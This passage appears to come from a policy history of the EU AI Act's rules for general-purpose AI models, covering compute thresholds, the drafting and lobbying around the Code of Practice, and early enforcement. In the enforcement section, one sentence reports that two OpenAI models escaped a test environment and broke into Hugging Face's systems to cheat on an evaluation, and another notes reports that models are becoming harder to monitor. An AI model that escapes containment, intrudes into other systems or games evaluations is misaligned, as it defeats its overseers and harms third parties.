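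FLI had already argued against self-regulation in July, when it wrote that a company profiting from a product should not decide whether it is safe to sell. The Future Society met commissioners' advisers three times in October and November. On 28 November, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government with concerns about the plan.

### What the final Act contains

The negotiators rejected self-regulation without penalties and adopted tiered rules. They had considered training-compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations, according to an analysis by The Future Society that Kutterer cites. They settled on 10^25. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a GPAI model with systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold and can also designate models below it as having systemic risk.

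A worked example shows what the number means. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word). Two of the six go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct the model. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of training text, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the sum is:

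6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the threshold. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 238 trillion tokens to reach it, about 15 times as much text as the larger model used. Google's worry about capable small models therefore applies to the final Act, which addresses it mainly by letting the Commission designate models individually.

Under Article 53, all GPAI providers must document their models, give downstream companies the information they need to comply, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which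 testers try to make a model misbehave. Kutterer also lists cybersecurity among these providers' duties.

The Act kept a code of practice, but as a way to comply with binding duties. Providers can follow a code or show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Article 56 allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025.

| Demand | What the Act provides | Result |
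|---|---|---|
| FLI: no exemption for excluding high-risk uses | Article 53 has no such exemption | Met |
| The Future Society: tiers based on compute | Article 51 has two tiers of model and a threshold of 10^25 | Met |
| FLI: the same duties for all GPAI | Article 53 covers all models; Article 55 only those with systemic risk | Partly met |
| FLI: duties in the Act itself | Articles 53 and 55 are binding, with fines under Article 101; Article 56 leaves details to a code | Partly met |
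| FLI: notice of planned releases | Article 52 requires notice that a model meets or will meet the systemic-risk test, but no release date | Partly met |
| FLI: an independent central agency | Articles 91 to 93 give strong central powers, but the AI Office is part of the Commission | Partly met |
| FLI: outside certification before deployment | Article 55 makes providers evaluate their own models; Article 92 allows official evaluations | Refused |
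| FLI: customer checks | Articles 53 and 55 do not require them | Refused |
| FLI: access for approved researchers | Article 92 allows access for official evaluations only | Refused |

The refusal to require outside certification matters most because the Act defines systemic risk vaguely. The definition printed with Article 55 on FLI's website covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models, and high-impact capabilities are those that match the most advanced models. Kutterer calls this circular. She also points out that most risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller models, so it is unclear which count as systemic. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act leaves providers to decide much of what systemic risk means. The auditors FLI proposed would at least have given someone other than the provider a say before release.

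The official powers are still considerable. The AI Office can demand documents under Article 91, as Christoph describes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when those documents are not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts for these evaluations and request access to the source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) specifies that access may extend to the model's weights (its learned parameters) and to everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

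Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, and Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. For smaller companies the maximum is €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined 30% of it, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules, withholding information, refusing access and ignoring a requested measure. Christoph reports a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 has no such tier.

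### Whether regulators can halt a model

The Commission can have a GPAI model taken off the EU market, and in urgent cases it can block a release. But developers do not need a licence to release one, and the Act contains no express power to stop a training run.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". Before requesting measures to reduce a systemic risk, it must have carried out an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern. The AI Office may start with a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the provider offers during it. A provider that ignores a request risks the full fine. On the wording of Articles 93 and 101 alone, though, the penalty for refusing to withdraw a model is a fine, which a very rich company might choose to pay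 while it fought the case in court.

The July 2026 regulation goes further by allowing the Commission to order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It can do so only if there is a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act and the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. This is the closest the Commission comes to having a power to stop a release in advance. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and Articles 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures. A provider could therefore challenge the power by arguing that Parliament and the Council had not granted it.

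The Act reaches training only indirectly. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Yet under Article 52 a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the systemic-risk test or learning that its model will meet it. The 405-billion-parameter model would pass 10^25 operations after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its training. Its developer would know the planned total beforehand, so notice could be due before training starts. The Commission reads the duty the same way. Its guidance on the powers that began in August 2026, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, puts the duty to notify at the point where a provider knows that a model in development will be among the most advanced.

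Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. This gives the AI Office a reason to ask what happened during training, but how the Office could make a developer stop training is less clear. The Commission might argue that pausing further training counts as reducing risk under Article 93, at least for a model already on sale, but that article does not mention training.

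A provider that keeps a model in-house may still have to follow the Act's rules. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. But a company that trained and used a systemic-risk model only in California would still have a good argument that EU law did not apply.

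FLI's pause letter had targeted training, but its trilogue paper four months later dealt with deployment and did not ask for any halt to training. Its closest request to one about training was for notice of planned releases. This focus suited a law based on product safety, which mostly applies when a company puts something on the market. If the negotiators had accepted FLI's certificate, a developer could still have trained any model, but it would have needed an auditor's approval to deploy the model in the EU.

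## The Code of Practice and the first use of the powers

Article 55 does not specify how to test the most capable models or who should do it. Parliament and the Council left such details to the Code of Practice, which gave FLI and its allies a second chance to win some of the outside checks that the trilogue negotiators had refused.

### Who wrote the Code

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) names the thirteen independent experts who drafted the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to identify systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means and how companies should govern it. Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, chaired the group on technical measures.

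The experts started in October 2024 and had nearly 430 submissions before they finished their first draft. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says more than 1,000 stakeholders had given input by the end. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* instead reports that over 1,000 expressed interest but fewer than 400 organisations took part.

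These groups could comment in writing on each draft, but the deadlines were short. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, with comments due two weeks later. The second followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, with comments due by 30 March. Participants could also attend working-group meetings and plenary sessions. Companies that developed models had separate workshops with the chairs, and the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) lists these workshops among the sources of the draft.

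Industry made up about 20% of the participants, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. Civil society groups pushed for stricter and more detailed duties, while companies called many of the duties unfeasible or beyond the scope of the Act.

FLI was one of the participants, while CEPS worked for the AI Office in a consortium with the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera. CEPS authors had suggested a voluntary code in 2022. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consortium prepared meetings, collected questions and summarised written comments for the drafters. Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of CEPS, where such membership cost €15,000 to €30,000 a year. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that these ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political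 problem. CEPS did not answer the investigators' questions. Summarising comments gives a contractor some influence over what the drafters notice, but the investigation contains no example of CEPS using that influence to favour a member.

### Outside evaluation and reporting before release

The experts' first draft of the Code already had a measure on "independent expert systemic risk and mitigation assessments" and another on notifications. Lobbying on the later drafts therefore can't have introduced either idea, although some of the 430 early submissions may have asked for them.

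The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included a separate commitment on outside assessment. It also stated that a provider might need to do less if a new model was likely to behave like models already in safe use. Industry lobbyists wanted outside assessment to be voluntary because the Act allowed either internal or external testing. Their position had some support in Article 55, which requires adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do it.

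Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the third draft made it harder for companies to opt out of outside assessment. She welcomed that change and the provisions on sharing information before deployment, but thought the draft as a whole was weaker. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, there was later talk of removing the outside assessment requirement, but it was kept.

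The final version has a large exception. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* quotes Markus Anderljung, one of the drafters, as saying that providers need outside evaluators if a model might "pose greater risk than models already on the EU market". The exception resembles the second draft's allowance for familiar models. It also means that someone, usually the provider, has to judge how risky a model is before outsiders test it. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* counts the evaluations among the Code's strengths but warns of possible loopholes.

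In 2023, FLI asked for auditors to certify every GPAI model before deployment. Under the Code, outsiders test some of the most capable models, but the provider still decides whether to release them, and a company can decline to sign. The Code gave FLI much less than it wanted, though more than the Act itself did.

Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that before providers put a model on the market, they must prepare a Model Report on how they assess and reduce systemic risk. They must also submit it to the AI Office, but the report is of little use if it arrives too late for the Office to act on. Pour Demain warned that "highly capable and risky models" could reach Europeans without the necessary checks. Its EU policy co-lead, Jimmy Farrell, also objected that companies had to publish their reports only after deployment,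 and that the public would see only summaries of redacted safety policies.

The Future Society complained more broadly that providers had won "unilateral discretion over the most fundamental aspects of risk management". Companies would identify the systemic risks themselves and decide what level of risk was unacceptable. A company that sets a lenient threshold can release its model even if an outside evaluator measures the risks accurately.

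### The letter of 25 June 2025

Two weeks before the Code came out, more than 40 people and organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. They included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy group. They asked her to resist lobbying against the Code and made three requests, which CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* sets out:

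- Outside testing should be mandatory for models with systemic risk, so that commercial pressure to release a model quickly could not affect the results.
- The Code should have a procedure for regular updates and another for emergency changes if a large-scale threat was imminent.
- The AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people and the whole Office to 200, to match the team that enforces the EU's law on online platforms.

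The signatories argued that the burden would be small because most of the duties would fall on five to fifteen companies, which already did much of what the Code required. They also warned that major providers had "drastically scaled back" their transparency and safety testing, according to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*.

It is unclear who organised the letter. CADE and CAIDP list signatories without naming an organiser, and ALLAI's *Open Letter* describes its president only as a co-signatory. FLI and The Future Society wanted similar things, but that is not enough to show that they organised it.

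The letter probably had little effect on the Code. The drafters presented an overview of the final text on 3 July, eight days after the letter, and every draft had included outside assessment. The letter may have made it harder to drop this requirement at the last moment. The request for staff was separate from the Code, and the Commission was still far from meeting it a year later.

### Privileged access for companies

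Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl investigated the drafting and concluded that large technology companies had used their better access to obtain a much weaker Code. In the plenaries, rights groups and other participants had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, and sources claimed that it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat, though they could react with emojis. Model providers could talk to the chairs directly in their workshops, while other participants did not get the minutes they had been promised.

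Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported guest list for those workshops. Google nevertheless complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. They did in the plenaries, but being outnumbered matters less to a company that can explain its objections to a chair in a small meeting.

The companies' other advantage was that the Code was voluntary. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on its participation. The drafters had reason to listen, because few people would take a code seriously if the main developers rejected it. One civil society representative expected the drafters to give companies "enough to get them to sign".

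The copyright measures are one example of how the text changed. The second draft required signatories to prohibit uses of their models that infringed copyright, while the third required them to make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. Google and Microsoft had objected to several of the second draft's copyright measures.

Not everyone outside industry thought the process was unfair. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC praised the chairs for their openness and was grateful for a workshop with civil society. Farrell called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society. Uuk and Laura Caroli, a former adviser to Benifei, thought it understandable that the people who would have to apply the Code had their own meetings, but noted that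 civil society did not get the same treatment.

The investigation is convincing about companies' access but less conclusive about its effect, because a drafter might have accepted a company's argument on its merits, and companies did not get everything they wanted. A non-profit representative told the investigators that industry had also resisted outside evaluation, but far less than the copyright rules. That may help explain why outside evaluation stayed in the code.

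### The dispute over fundamental rights

In the second draft, signatories had to assess five systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination and loss of human oversight. Other risks to fundamental rights, such as invasions of privacy, were listed for "consideration". Providers were also to look for warning signs such as a tendency to deceive, "power-seeking" and the ability to self-replicate. FLI had long worried about dangers like these, but their inclusion does not show that FLI was responsible for it. One of the drafters' criteria was whether major international frameworks already recognised a risk.

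The third draft moved discrimination to the optional list of risks. Google and Microsoft had asked for this in identical wording in papers obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory. The four risks that remained mandatory were the ones that safety groups tend to stress.

The drafters justified the change by saying that other parts of the Act and other laws, including the EU's data-protection law, dealt better with risks to rights. Some defenders of the change also cited the Act's definition of systemic risk, which ties it to high-impact capabilities. On this reading, discrimination might not qualify as a systemic risk, because a small, weak model can discriminate too.

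On 25 March 2025, eight of the Act's negotiators for Parliament and the Council, including Benifei and Voss, protested to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. They argued that the drafters had confused how a model is classified with what its provider must assess. A model's capabilities help determine whether it belongs in the systemic-risk category. Once it does, its provider must assess all the systemic risks it poses, and the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly mentions fundamental rights.

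The legislators had written the definition badly, and both sides could find support in its wording. But the negotiators came from four political groups and the Council presidency, and their agreement is good evidence of what the legislators intended.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, and other rights groups made further arguments in a letter to Virkkunen, *Civil society's urgent warning*. They pointed out that outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had chosen, so making a risk optional weakened the outside checks as well. They also objected that the change moved responsibility to downstream companies, even though a model's training could be the source of the problem. FLI had made the same argument in 2022. Providers could now choose whether to assess discrimination, the harm FLI had used to win support for covering GPAI.

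CDT's separate analysis, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), cited research on bias against speakers of an American dialect. The bias was greater in larger models, even though they processed the dialect better. If that holds more widely, some discrimination depends on a model's scale, which weakens the argument from the definition.

Critics had feared since 2022 that attention to extreme risks would push present harms aside. The third draft did demote discrimination, but safety groups don't seem to have caused the change. The known requests for it came from Google and Microsoft. Among safety groups, The Future Society and Pour Demain signed the rights groups' letter opposing it, but FLI did not.

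The drafters partly gave way. ALLAI found that the final Code had dropped the language playing down fundamental rights and that it required providers to consider these rights when identifying systemic risks. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* also welcomed the change. But the drafters did not put discrimination back on the list of specified risks, which kept the other four. According to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Benifei considered the provisions on rights secure, but a group of lawmakers complained of last-minute removals.

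### Industry's last objections

Some companies wanted to delay the rules themselves. On 30 June 2025, 33 start-up founders and investors called the Code incomplete and argued that nobody could comply with rules that did not yet exist in workable form. Three days later, the heads of 46 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the duties on GPAI and high-risk systems. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said even the final Code placed "a disproportionate burden on AI providers".

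*EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) replied that the binding duties were in Articles 53 and 55 and that companies had known the starting date for a year. Only a few companies faced the strictest rules, and many had already published safety frameworks. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched the industry's best practices.

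The last point answers the complaint about burden well, but it also supports The Future Society's view that the Code contained little that companies were not already doing. The founders had a better case on timing. The Commission published the Code on 10 July, more than two months late, and the duties began on 2 August. Smaller firms had three weeks to study a document meant to explain their legal duties, although the AI Office could not fine anyone for another year.

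Mistral, whose chief executive had signed the request for a pause, announced that it would sign the Code and called the rules "manageable". Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed as well, as Christoph notes, but Meta did not. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was adequate. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions.

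### Enforcement since August 2026

FLI also lobbied on how the Commission would use its powers. In April 2026, *Feedback on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) made seven recommendations on the Commission's draft procedures. The Future of Life Institute (2026) wanted the regulation to spell out what access evaluators would get to a model, because without it the Commission might fail to detect systemic risks. The July 2026 regulation describes such access in detail, but this does not prove that FLI's comments changed the text, because FLI had also praised provisions already in the draft.

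The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The unit responsible for evaluating models then had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The signatories of the June 2025 letter had asked for 100 in the safety unit, and Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 for GPAI supervision by 2030. The three figures may not cover the same jobs, but 36 is far below both recommendations. The Commission also cannot enforce the rules until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

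The unit soon had to deal with a serious case. In July, two OpenAI models had escaped from a secure test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

On 24 August the AI Office sent GPAI providers its first formal requests for information. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative until then and thought it now expected companies to have their documents ready. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and reports from downstream companies, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

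By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents, asking how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by Russell and two members of Parliament, sent a letter in November to the European Council, where the heads of the EU's governments meet. They asked for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, including model evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They argued that the strictest duties still depended on what companies reported about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about training compute and test results. They also wanted the EU to back Canada's proposal for an international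 Technology Stability Board for AI.

According to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, Bengio and Russell signed another letter, to von der Leyen and Virkkunen, urging the Commission to make full use of its powers over systemic-risk models. Bengio had helped to write the rules he was asking the Commission to enforce.

The enforcement steps that Uuk and Mätzler describe are all requests for information. The three groups were still asking for evaluations in November, which suggests that the Commission had not yet begun any. There were no reports of a fine or a restricted model by early December.

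Some of the people who lobbied on the rules now advise the officials who enforce them. Nicolas Moës, who worked on the definition of GPAI at The Future Society, is vice-chair of the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. In November, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the rights group CDT Europe became co-chair of the Act's Advisory Forum, which also includes companies. The Scientific Panel is more directly involved in enforcement because it can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and the Office can then evaluate the model. Moës can therefore help start an evaluation, but the Commission decides whether to restrict a model or fine its provider.
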